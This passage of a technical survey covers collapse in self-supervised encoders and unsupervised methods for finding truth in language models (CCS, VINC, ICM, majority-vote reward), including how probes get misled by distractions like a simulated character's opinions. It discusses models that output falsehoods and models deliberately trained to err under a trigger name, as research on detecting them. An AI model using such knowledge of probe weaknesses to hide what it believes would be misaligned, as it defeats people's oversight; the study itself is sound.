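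| No stop-gradient | 0.1 | Collapse |
| No predictor | 0.1 | Collapse |
| Predictor with fixed random weights | 1.5 | Loss stayed high |
| No batch normalisation in the added layers | 34.6 | No collapse, but poor features |

Without a predictor, the stop-gradient doesn't prevent collapse. Each half of the loss sends a gradient to only one of the two vectors, and together these gradients equal half the gradient of the same loss without the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient therefore only halves the step, and training still moves the encoder towards a constant output.

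It is less clear why the full method avoids a constant output. Chen and He suggest that training alternates between two problems. One fits the encoder to a stored target for each image, and the other replaces each target with the encoder's average output over altered views of that image. The predictor would then approximate this average. In support, they report that training still worked when they computed the targets many steps in advance, and that it reached 55.0% when they replaced the predictor with a running average of each image's targets. They acknowledge, however, that this hypothesis does not explain why collapse is prevented. They tentatively suggest that a randomly initialised network is unlikely to produce constant targets, and that the optimiser never adjusts all the targets together towards a constant.

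Zhang and colleagues dispute the predictor's role in this account. The running average changes the target and the predictor acts on the other side of the comparison, so the success of one is little evidence about the other. The encoder collapsed when they left out the predictor and averaged each target over 10 or 25 views. It also collapsed when they put predictors on both sides, or only on the target side.

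In their own explanation, they compare SimSiam's gradient with that of a symmetric network, which collapses. The two gradients differ by a part shared by all images and a part specific to each image. The shared part pushes vectors away from their common average, as in the experiment with the other images, and the specific part reduces correlations between dimensions. They found that even a predictor consisting of a single learned offset prevented collapse.

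This is better evidence about the forces acting during training, and it links SimSiam to contrastive learning, but it does not guarantee that a given encoder's outputs will stay spread out. Neither explanation includes network size, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### Partial collapse in small encoders

In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained SimSiam on ImageNet with three standard networks. ResNet-50 reached 68.1% accuracy, but the smaller ResNet-18 reached only 30.0%. ResNet-34, which is deeper than ResNet-18 but no wider, did worse at 16.8%. Width appeared to matter more than depth, since a wider network with 26 layers and fewer parameters than ResNet-34 reached 61.7%.

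The encoders had partly collapsed. Chen and He had checked for collapse by measuring the standard deviation of each output, which would miss an encoder that copies one varying number into several outputs. Li and colleagues used the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_d of the output vectors, because copying leaves some of these at zero. Their measure averages the share of the total that the largest i singular values account for, over every i from 1 to d:

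collapse measure = (1/d) Σᵢ (σ₁ + … + σᵢ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d)

The measure is about 0.5 if all singular values are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. It is about 0.75 for an encoder whose 512 outputs vary equally along 256 directions and not at all along the rest.

More training data made the problem worse. With the number of training steps held constant, ResNet-18 was most accurate when trained on 5% of ImageNet and ResNet-34 when trained on 10%. Beyond those points, accuracy fell as the data set grew. From 5% upwards, about 80 of ResNet-18's 512 singular values dropped to zero. The turning point was not visible in the loss. For all but the smallest subsets, the loss was almost the same on training images as on new ones, so overfitting cannot explain the decline.

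Across 22 encoders, the loss alone explained 6% of the variation in accuracy and the collapse measure alone explained 21%. A linear formula using both explained 95%. This is direct evidence that agreement between views is a poor predictor of an encoder's usefulness unless one also knows how far its outputs spread. The formula may not transfer to other methods, because all 22 were SimSiam encoders of two small sizes.

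Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, from 30.0% to 48.3% by training it on successive portions of the data at first and on all of it afterwards. They could not fully explain why this helped. BYOL, an earlier method that computes its targets with a running average of the encoder's parameters, reached 47.6% with ResNet-18 and showed no such collapse.

The largest improvement came from training ResNet-18 to reproduce the fixed vectors of a trained ResNet-50, which raised its accuracy to 58.9%. The small network could therefore encode much more information than it did after SimSiam training.

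### Regularisers with a target distribution

More recent work has returned to explicit spread terms, much of it on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the vector of one view from that of another. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, argue that earlier safeguards do not constrain the outputs enough. Variances and covariances, for instance, do not determine a distribution. If one output is normally distributed with variance 1, and a second equals the first for half the images and its negative for the other half, then both variances are 1 and the covariance is zero. VICReg's spread terms would not penalise this, even though the two outputs always have the same absolute value.

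LeJEPA asks for a particular distribution, the isotropic Gaussian, in which all outputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its spread term, SIGReg, works in three steps:

1. It picks random directions and projects every vector in the batch onto each of them.
2. For each direction, it compares the resulting numbers with the standard normal distribution.
3. It averages the discrepancies over the directions.

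For N projected numbers u₁, …, u_N, the discrepancy is:

T = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where φ(t) is the mean of e^(itu) over the batch

The function φ describes the distribution of the projected numbers and equals e^(−t²/2) for a standard normal distribution, while w gives less weight to large t. With the weighting in the published code, a constant encoder scores at least 0.41N, or about 105 for a batch of 256. A batch drawn from the target distribution scores about 1.06 on average. In the two-output example, projecting onto the diagonal gives exactly zero for half the images, so the projected numbers are far from normally distributed.

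Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. They also prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the best choice when the later task is unknown. For simple linear predictors, outputs with unequal variances give a more biased predictor on some task than outputs with the same total variance spread equally. For two nonlinear methods, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the main part of the bias under smoothness conditions. These results concern the target and a test with unlimited samples and directions, whereas real training uses finite batches.

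LeJEPA trained without a predictor, a stop-gradient or a separate target network, and it reached 79% on ImageNet with a large vision transformer. Its total loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with accuracy on later tasks. SimSiam's loss had been almost useless for predicting that accuracy, presumably because it contained no spread term.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* how much finite batches weaken SIGReg. They took batches of 256 vectors with 64 dimensions, confined the vectors to fewer directions and adjusted them to score as well as possible on SIGReg. Every batch confined to 48 directions scored better than all 1,000 genuine Gaussian batches. At 32 directions, 90% still passed the test.

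Testing more directions does not help. When vectors occupy r of d dimensions with equal variance, the variance along a random direction varies by 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), which is 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. Sampling alone produces a similar variation of about 2/N, or 0.008 for a batch of 256. Only a larger batch makes it possible to tell the two sources of variation apart. At N = 1,024, the sampling variation falls to 0.002, and the test rejected the 48-direction batches.

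Those batches were built to pass, but encoders trained with SIGReg also fell short of the target. Das and Chaudhari measured the effective number of directions with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the independent directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It would be 64 for 64 outputs of equal variance. The trained encoder reached 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200, which is a mild partial collapse, far from a constant output.

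Their second objection is that the consistency penalty conflicts with the target itself, an isotropic Gaussian, which requires length and direction to be independent. When all views of an image have vectors of length ρ, the penalty is proportional to the sum of ρ²D over images, where D measures how far the views' directions disagree. Suppose two images have D = 1 and D = 3, and one is assigned vectors of length 1 and the other vectors of length 2. The sum is 4 + 3 = 7 if the first image has the longer vectors and 1 + 12 = 13 if the second does. The penalty is therefore lower when ambiguous images have short vectors, which makes length depend on direction.

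Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate requirements for the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.0% when they also enforced independence, and to 81.0% without it. The final version, PolarReg, reached 82.4%. These results are consistent with the optimality proof for linear predictors, which concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, but they suggest that image classification is not that worst case. Das and Chaudhari also prove that vectors with the required lengths and directions cannot collapse, because their mean square along any direction lies within 2/√d of 1.

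Newer methods still use some of the older devices. PolarReg uses a stop-gradient when it computes a slightly better-spread target for each vector and pulls the vector towards it. The gradient approximates that of an explicit spread term, so the stop-gradient has a known purpose. LeJEPA gains a little accuracy with vision transformers from averaging the encoder's parameters over training. Older methods with separate target networks, such as DINO and iBOT, also remain strong. In Das and Chaudhari's comparison on the full ImageNet, PolarReg reached 76.7% with a medium-sized vision transformer after 400 passes through the data, compared with 78.2% for DINO and 79.8% for iBOT.

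### What spread terms leave open

Suppose every photograph contains a faint serial number that survives all the alterations. An encoder could ignore the rest of the picture and map each serial number to its own random Gaussian vector. The two views of each photograph would then agree perfectly, and the outputs would be well spread.

| Loss | Constant encoder | Serial-number encoder |
|---|---|---|
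| Contrastive, 256 candidates, τ = 0.1 | 5.5 | about 0.01 |
| VICReg | 49.5 | close to 0 in a very large batch |
| SimSiam | −1 | −1 |
| SIGReg, batch of 256 | at least 105 | about 1.06 |

The spread terms exclude the constant output but not this stable, irrelevant rule. They prescribe how the outputs should be distributed, and an encoder can match that distribution just as well by encoding a serial number as by encoding the objects in the picture. Researchers also disagree about which distribution to prescribe. Das and Chaudhari list recent variants of LeJEPA that spread the vectors evenly over a sphere or concentrate them near a lower-dimensional part of the space.

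The choice of alterations determines which features an encoder can use to meet the requirement that its outputs be spread out. *Masked Siamese ConvNets* (Jing, Zhu and LeCun, 2022) considers a useful feature and a trivial one that both meet this requirement. A good alteration changes the trivial feature a great deal and the useful one hardly at all, so relying on the trivial feature raises the loss. For example, two crops of one photograph have similar colours, so an encoder could match them by their colour histograms alone unless the colours are randomly shifted.

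Jing and colleagues varied how they altered the training images while keeping the network and the contrastive loss the same. When they only hid random squares of each image, accuracy was 21.0%. Filtering the images to remove the edges of the squares, varying the shape of the hidden area and adding ordinary cropping raised it to 40.0%. Filling the hidden areas with noise, which disrupted the colour histogram, gave 48.2%. Hiding different areas in each colour channel, together with colour shifts and blurring, brought it to 65.1%. The loss encouraged all these encoders to spread out their outputs, but the features that distinguished those outputs were not equally useful.

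Choosing an alteration also means assuming that the later task does not need the altered property. Das and Chaudhari used the length of PolarReg's vectors to detect unusual images. This method detected heavy pixelation and chest X-rays but missed mild blur and changes in contrast, which the training alterations had taught the encoder to ignore. Detecting faded or slightly blurred photographs would require different alterations.

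## Finding true statements by consistency

Researchers have also used consistency in place of labels when nobody knows the right answers. A language model's activations may carry information about whether a statement is true even when the model outputs a falsehood, for instance because its training rewarded text that human raters believed, whether or not it was true. If people cannot check the statement, they have no labels for training a detector. But they know that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a detector's outputs for the two should reverse, like a judge's verdicts in a swap test.

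### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. There are four steps:

1. Write a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
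2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Centre the activations. This means subtracting the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same separately for "No".
4. Train the probe to turn the results into p₊ and p₋, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true.

The probe computes σ(θ·φ + b), where φ is the centred activation vector, θ and b are learned, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its loss on one question is:

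loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term, a consistency penalty, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, a confidence term, is zero when at least one of them is 0. Four probes show how the terms interact.

| Output (p₊, p₋) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
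| (1, 0) for every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term because a probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies the consistency penalty. The confidence term would not be enough alone, since a probe that calls both the "yes" and "no" versions of a question false has zero loss on it. Even with both terms, a probe that answers "yes" to every question has zero loss, though its answers contain no information. The confidence term makes the two outputs within a pair differ, while a spread term would make outputs differ between questions.

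Centring stops a linear probe from answering "yes" every time. After centring, the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations each average to zero, so the average of θ·φ + b is b for both groups. To answer "yes" every time, the probe would need θ·φ + b to be well above zero for every "Yes" version and well below zero for every "No" version, which is impossible if both groups have the same average. A probe that ignores the activations does best by outputting 0.4 for everything, which gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2.

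Neither centring nor the loss determines whether a high probe output means true or false. A probe that gives 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one also has zero loss. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the higher accuracy, though they also describe how logical conjunctions could identify the correct reading without labels.

Averaged over ten data sets and five models, CCS reached an accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after an adjustment that split them evenly between the two options, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers were. Starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

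### Any yes-or-no feature reaches the optimum

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have the required consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has it. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has some chosen feature, such as containing the word "the", and 0 if it does not. Now take the probe with p₊ = h(q) and p₋ = 1 − h(q):

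- Its consistency penalty is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Its confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- Its prediction, the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, is ½(h + h) = h.

The probe outputs only the chosen feature, h, and achieves the lowest possible loss. If h is always 1, the probe answers "yes" to every question. A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers, and the true pattern does not have a lower loss than any other.

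A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. If a probe outputs (0.9, 0.2) on some question, replacing each probability with 1 minus itself gives (0.1, 0.8), which reverses the answer. The original loss is 0.05 for the first output and 0.02 for the second, because the confidence term rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and changed the term to reward probabilities near either 0 or 1, which makes the loss 0.02 for both outputs. Flipping a trained probe's answers on any selection of questions therefore doesn't change the modified loss.

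These theorems do not show that a linear probe can represent every such feature or that training would find it.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To find out what probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the data. Their first experiment used activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, as it processed questions about whether a film review was positive or negative. They appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both versions of a question. They then trained 50 probes from different random starting points.

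CCS classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced its accuracy on the reviews to 50%, which is chance. A substantial number of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods behaved similarly: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and a method that sorts those differences into two clusters.

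The second experiment used a more realistic distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion, even though it was unrelated to the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, but it took several in a model trained to follow instructions.

In the third, Alice's opinion was only implied. The examples in the prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the two standard methods mostly stayed accurate. This result seems fragile, because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three other models.

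The probes also may not have tracked what Alice believed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe in the second experiment could have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. Whether it tracked her belief or this match, the probe was not classifying the review.

Even without a deliberate distraction, the results depended on the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes trained on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally. If the probes had found the model's knowledge, these instructions should have made no difference. Without labels, a developer also couldn't tell which prompt worked better.

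### How a shared word survives centring

The banana result looks impossible at first. The word is the same in both versions of a question, so it should cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain it by supposing that the model represents combinations of features along directions of their own. One such direction could record whether the answer and the added word form one of two particular combinations:

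| Answer | Added word | Value of the combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | +1 |
| Negative | Banana | −1 |
| Positive | Shed | −1 |
| Negative | Shed | +1 |

The feature has opposite values on the two versions of each question, as the consistency penalty requires. It averages zero over the "positive" versions and over the "negative" ones, so centring does not change it. A probe along this direction outputs (1, 0) for every banana question and (0, 1) for every shed question. This is the probe from the theorem, with h equal to 1 for banana questions.

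Centring the banana questions as a separate group removes the feature, because every "positive" version in that group has the value +1. Laurito and colleagues find such groups by averaging the two activations for each question, which cancels the difference between the answers, and clustering the averages. They then centre each cluster separately. With random words added to the prompts, this raised accuracy on the model Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for PCA, while a probe trained on labels reached 0.94.

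The remedy assumes that each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. If every review in a cluster were positive, centring that cluster would remove the information about truth along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues also acknowledge that the remedy does not separate the model's knowledge from that of a simulated character.

### Few candidates or many

One defence of CCS is that only a few features in a language model will look like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features. Predicting internet text requires a model to keep track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is largely self-consistent.

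They also cite work by Fabien Roger, who built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because many different planes can separate the same two clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, so probes that point in different directions may still give the same answers. The banana and Alice experiments are more informative because the answers changed.

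Both sides accept that CCS often finds true answers on ordinary data sets, but they disagree about whether it succeeds because truth is consistent. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They also cite an estimate by Scott Emmons that PCA is about 97–98% as effective as CCS, although PCA does not explicitly require consistency.

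However, PCA does reward it indirectly. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, showed this using a standard identity. If A and B are the scores of a statement and its negation along some direction, then:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

PCA finds the direction with the largest variance of A − B. This variance is large when scores vary widely between questions and a high score for a statement goes with a low score for its negation. The first condition acts as a spread term and the second as a consistency penalty.

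EleutherAI built a more general method from these parts, known as VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. Like VICReg, it combines agreement within groups with variance between them. The extended version, VINC-S, looks for the direction of length 1 that maximises:

αV − βP − 2γC + δS

- V is the variance of scores between statements, added up over the two sides of the pairs.
- P is the average variance among paraphrases of one statement, also added up over both sides.
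- C is the covariance between the scores of statements and their negations.
- S measures how far apart the average scores of labelled true and false statements lie, if there are any labels.

The weights α, β, γ and δ are zero or positive. The length restriction prevents the method from reducing P by shrinking all the scores. The direction that maximises the whole expression can be computed exactly, so the result, unlike that of CCS, does not depend on a random starting point.

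The test used models trained to make systematic errors when a prompt mentioned Bob and to answer truthfully when it mentioned Alice. EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance). The best settings averaged 0.648 over all layers of the models. A direction drawn between the averages of labelled true and false statements reached 0.63, and PCA reached 0.611.

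These differences are small, and EleutherAI describe the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. The details also count against the idea behind CCS. The variance term helped and paraphrase agreement may have helped slightly, but negation consistency made results worse when averaged over all layers, and all of the best settings gave it no weight.

Requiring agreement across paraphrases may not rule out a character's opinion, since this can stay the same under every rewording, just as the truth does. Farquhar and colleagues similarly expect stricter consistency requirements in general to eliminate crude distractions, such as the added words, but not the beliefs of simulated people.

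### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, or ICM, does not look for a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have the model label a whole set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from the others. If the labels in a prompt mark correct solutions as true and incorrect ones as false, a pretrained model can often recognise the pattern and continue it. Random labels give it nothing to continue. The score for a set of labels is:

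U = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − number of logical conflicts

The search for a high score works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable given the current labels.
3. Resolve any logical conflicts by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
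4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it with a probability that is smaller for larger falls and declines as the search proceeds.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes choosing an example that already has a label so that earlier mistakes can be corrected.

Wen and colleagues recognise that predictability alone has a degenerate solution, because a model can easily predict the next label if all the others are the same. They add logical constraints to exclude it, under which two different answers to the same mathematical problem cannot both be labelled true, nor can both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

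As worded, these constraints rule out labelling everything true, but they allow labelling everything false. Suppose there are ten problems, each with two different answers, exactly one of which is right. Suppose also that the model would predict each label with probability 0.99 if all the labels were the same, and 0.8 if the labels were correct. Let α be 1. The formula counts each conflict twice because it sums over both orders of a pair.

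| Labels | Predictability | Conflicts | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | −0.2 | 20 | −20.2 |
| Correct | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| All false | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Labelling every statement false gets the best score. For comparisons between two answers, a stricter rule could require exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" to be true, but this would rule out ties. Applying the same rule to mathematics would be a mistake, since two different answers can both be wrong.

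ICM's labels were accurate in the experiments, so it evidently did not end in this degenerate solution. Two things presumably helped: the search starts from a mixture of labels and changes only a few at a time, and the model has already learned something about what a correct solution looks like. But neither guarantees that the search will avoid the degenerate solution, and the score does not rule it out.

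Wen and colleagues found that training on ICM's labels gave about the same accuracy as training on the reference labels of three benchmarks, which covered mathematical solutions, common misconceptions, and the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses. On the last benchmark, ICM's labels clearly outperformed those from individual human annotators. In another test, which was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with the true labels, while five human annotators reached 60%.

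They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 comparisons. Averaged over all categories, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to make it fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was the one that mentioned the sun, and the model was given no information about this rule. ICM can only bring out a concept that the model already associates with the task.

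Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain the successes in the same way. They argue that the supervision comes from pretraining, which has taught the model which sets of answers belong together. Their theorem concerns methods that choose labels by accuracy on N known examples minus this penalty:

√[(−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

P is the prior probability of the complete set of labels, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 known examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.32 if P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 0.15 if P is 2⁻²⁰. Qiu and colleagues prove that the prior closest to the process that generates the true labels gives the best worst-case guarantee, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest available prior.

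A pretrained model may also assign a fairly high probability to a long run of identical labels, but such a run would do badly on known examples that include both labels. ICM has no known examples, so N = 0 and the formula gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture for this purely unsupervised case.

### Distractions in more realistic data

CCS and ICM did well on data sets in which truth was prominent, the labels were roughly balanced and every question had an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when each of these conditions fails. They used Llama 3.1 models to compare several methods, including CCS and PCA. In place of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute. In this method, the model repeatedly labels examples and sees its previous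 labels in the next prompt. They also tested easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then judges harder material.

For the first condition, they took school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K data set, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They chose one of the two solutions at random and gave it a distracting feature:

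| Feature added to a random solution | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

The strength of the distraction evidently matters. A character's agreement probably stands out more in the model's activations than grammatical tense does, which would fit the earlier results with Alice.

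Naturally occurring distractions were harder to avoid, even when the prompt stated the question clearly. LIAR is a collection of political statements with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's predictions matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly all still did when it asked about correctness. On comments from a news site, most methods' predictions matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

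### Why unbalanced data defeat remedies against constants

Suppose a developer wants to detect malicious code, and 990 of 1,000 scripts are harmless. The correct labels differ from constant ones for only ten scripts. Any remedy that penalises constant outputs also penalises nearly constant outputs, even correct ones. The adjustment that Burns and colleagues applied to the models' own answers is an extreme case. It would label half of these scripts malicious, so at least 490 labels would be wrong.

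Centring causes a subtler loss. Let the activations contain a number that is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If half of the questions have the answer "yes", this number averages zero over the "Yes" versions and over the "No" versions, and centring does not change it. If most of the answers are "yes", centring subtracts most of the truth signal:

| Share of questions answered "yes" | Centred values if the answer is yes | Centred values if the answer is no | Variance |
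|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 1 |
| 90% | +0.2, −0.2 | −1.8, +1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | +0.02, −0.02 | −1.98, +1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0, 0 | none | 0 |

The first value in each pair belongs to the "Yes" version and the second to the "No" version. At 99%, the signal for the common answer is so weak that ordinary noise can reverse it. A distraction that divides the questions evenly keeps its full signal. Even if its values are only +0.25 and −0.25, its variance is 0.06, which is more than that of the truth, so PCA would choose the distraction. At 100%, the probe cannot distinguish "all these statements are true" from "always answer yes", and centring removes both. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing the labels in their data sets, but a developer needs labels to do that.

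In experiments by Canavan and colleagues, CCS and PCA did significantly worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct than when half were, but did as well or better when all were incorrect. The calculation predicts equal harm in both cases, so a single number with two possible values is too simple a model. Incorrect solutions may vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some useful variation after centring, but the experiments did not test this.

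The problem was clearer with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which does not use the sequences, reached 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post on the same study, Canavan and colleagues note that performance was low even on balanced data, partly because of conspicuous features such as length.

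Logical constraints do not require balanced labels, but they only work on examples that can contradict each other, such as two answers to the same problem. Two unrelated scripts can both be harmless, so ICM's constraints would not stop it from labelling every script harmless.

### Questions without an answer

The confidence term in CCS, which was meant to exclude uninformative probes, also penalises justified uncertainty. When a question has no correct answer, outputs of (0.5, 0.5) would be appropriate, but they give a loss of 0.25, while an arbitrary (1, 0) gives a loss of zero.

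Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the claims intermediate ones. They measured how much of the variance in scores across an equal mixture of the two came from the mathematics. At 50%, the political claims would contribute as much as the mathematics. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variance.

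The failures had different causes. Some probes had learned to tell mathematics from politics, a stable but irrelevant rule that was available because the two were mixed. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are highly predictable from one another, and ICM also rewards that predictability.

### Two attempted remedies

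Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. One was to train a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy examples. The unlabelled data would show which features matter in the difficult task, and the labels would exclude the irrelevant ones. This works only if following the irrelevant features also produces errors on the easy examples. Political leaning, for instance, has no obvious bearing on which of two numbers is larger, so labels for such comparisons may do little to penalise a probe that also follows it.

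The other remedy was to combine 128 or 256 probes, using random directions or the leading directions from PCA. One version weighted the probes by their performance on the labelled easy examples. Another used no labels, and added each probe either as it was or with its answers reversed, depending on which agreed better with the probes already in the combination. Like majority-vote rewards, this can strengthen whatever the probes have in common, whether or not it is the truth.

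Both remedies sometimes improved the results, but neither did so reliably on any of the three problems. Combined PCA probes were the only ones to follow factual correctness rather than political leaning on LIAR, but they still tended to follow toxicity on the news comments. Canavan and colleagues could tell which feature the probes followed because they had labels for testing. A developer who used these methods because no labels existed would not know whether a probe had followed the intended feature.

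## Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Unlike internal coherence maximisation, which fixes its labels before training begins, majority-vote reward generates new labels at every training step, using the same model those labels are training. Developers use majority-vote reward mainly for mathematics and science questions, where the final answers are short enough for a program to compare without an answer key.

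### How a vote becomes a reward

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the highly rewarded ones. One training step goes as follows:

1. Sample several complete solutions to a question, for example 16.
2. Take the commonest final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in this answer and 0 to the others.
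4. Update the model so that the rewarded solutions become more probable, combining many questions in a single update.

Suppose ten of the 16 solutions give the answer 12 and six give 15. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, subtracts the question's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The ten solutions get a weight of +0.77 and the six get −1.29. If all 16 had agreed, every reward would equal the average, and the question would contribute nothing to the update.

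*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives the condition that the vote must be more accurate than a single answer at each step for this to be expected to help. That is often true at the start of training, because a model's mistakes tend to be scattered over many wrong answers, while its correct solutions all reach the same answer.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Majority voting can also fail to improve accuracy. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the model samples enough answers for the more probable one to always win the vote. On half of the questions the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other half 40%. A single answer is right 50% of the time on average. The vote is right on the first half and wrong on the second, so its accuracy is also 50%.

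He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how such a model changes. Let p be the probability of the winning answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the model as it was at the start of the round. If each round of training runs to its optimum, then:

new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the example develops like this:

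| Round | Right answer, first half (%) | Right answer, second half (%) | Accuracy (%) | Agreement between two samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 52 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 68 |
| 2 | 92 | 8 | 50 | 85 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 50 | 94 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The initial agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on both halves. Training almost doubles it but doesn't change accuracy. Someone who saw only the agreement would conclude that the model had become much more reliable.

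He and colleagues prove a general version of this result under two conditions. The same answer must win the vote in every round, and its probability must rise in every round. The model then converges to always giving the initial majority answer. The second condition is slightly too weak as worded, since a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The theorem's convergence rate, e^(−1/β), applies when every round runs to its optimum, as in the table. In practice each round takes only one step towards that optimum.

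With small samples, the first condition can fail by chance. In a vote among 16 samples, an answer with 60% probability wins about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. On some questions, the model will therefore drift towards the answer that was less common at first. In this example the drift is as likely to help as to harm, so the expected accuracy is still 50%.

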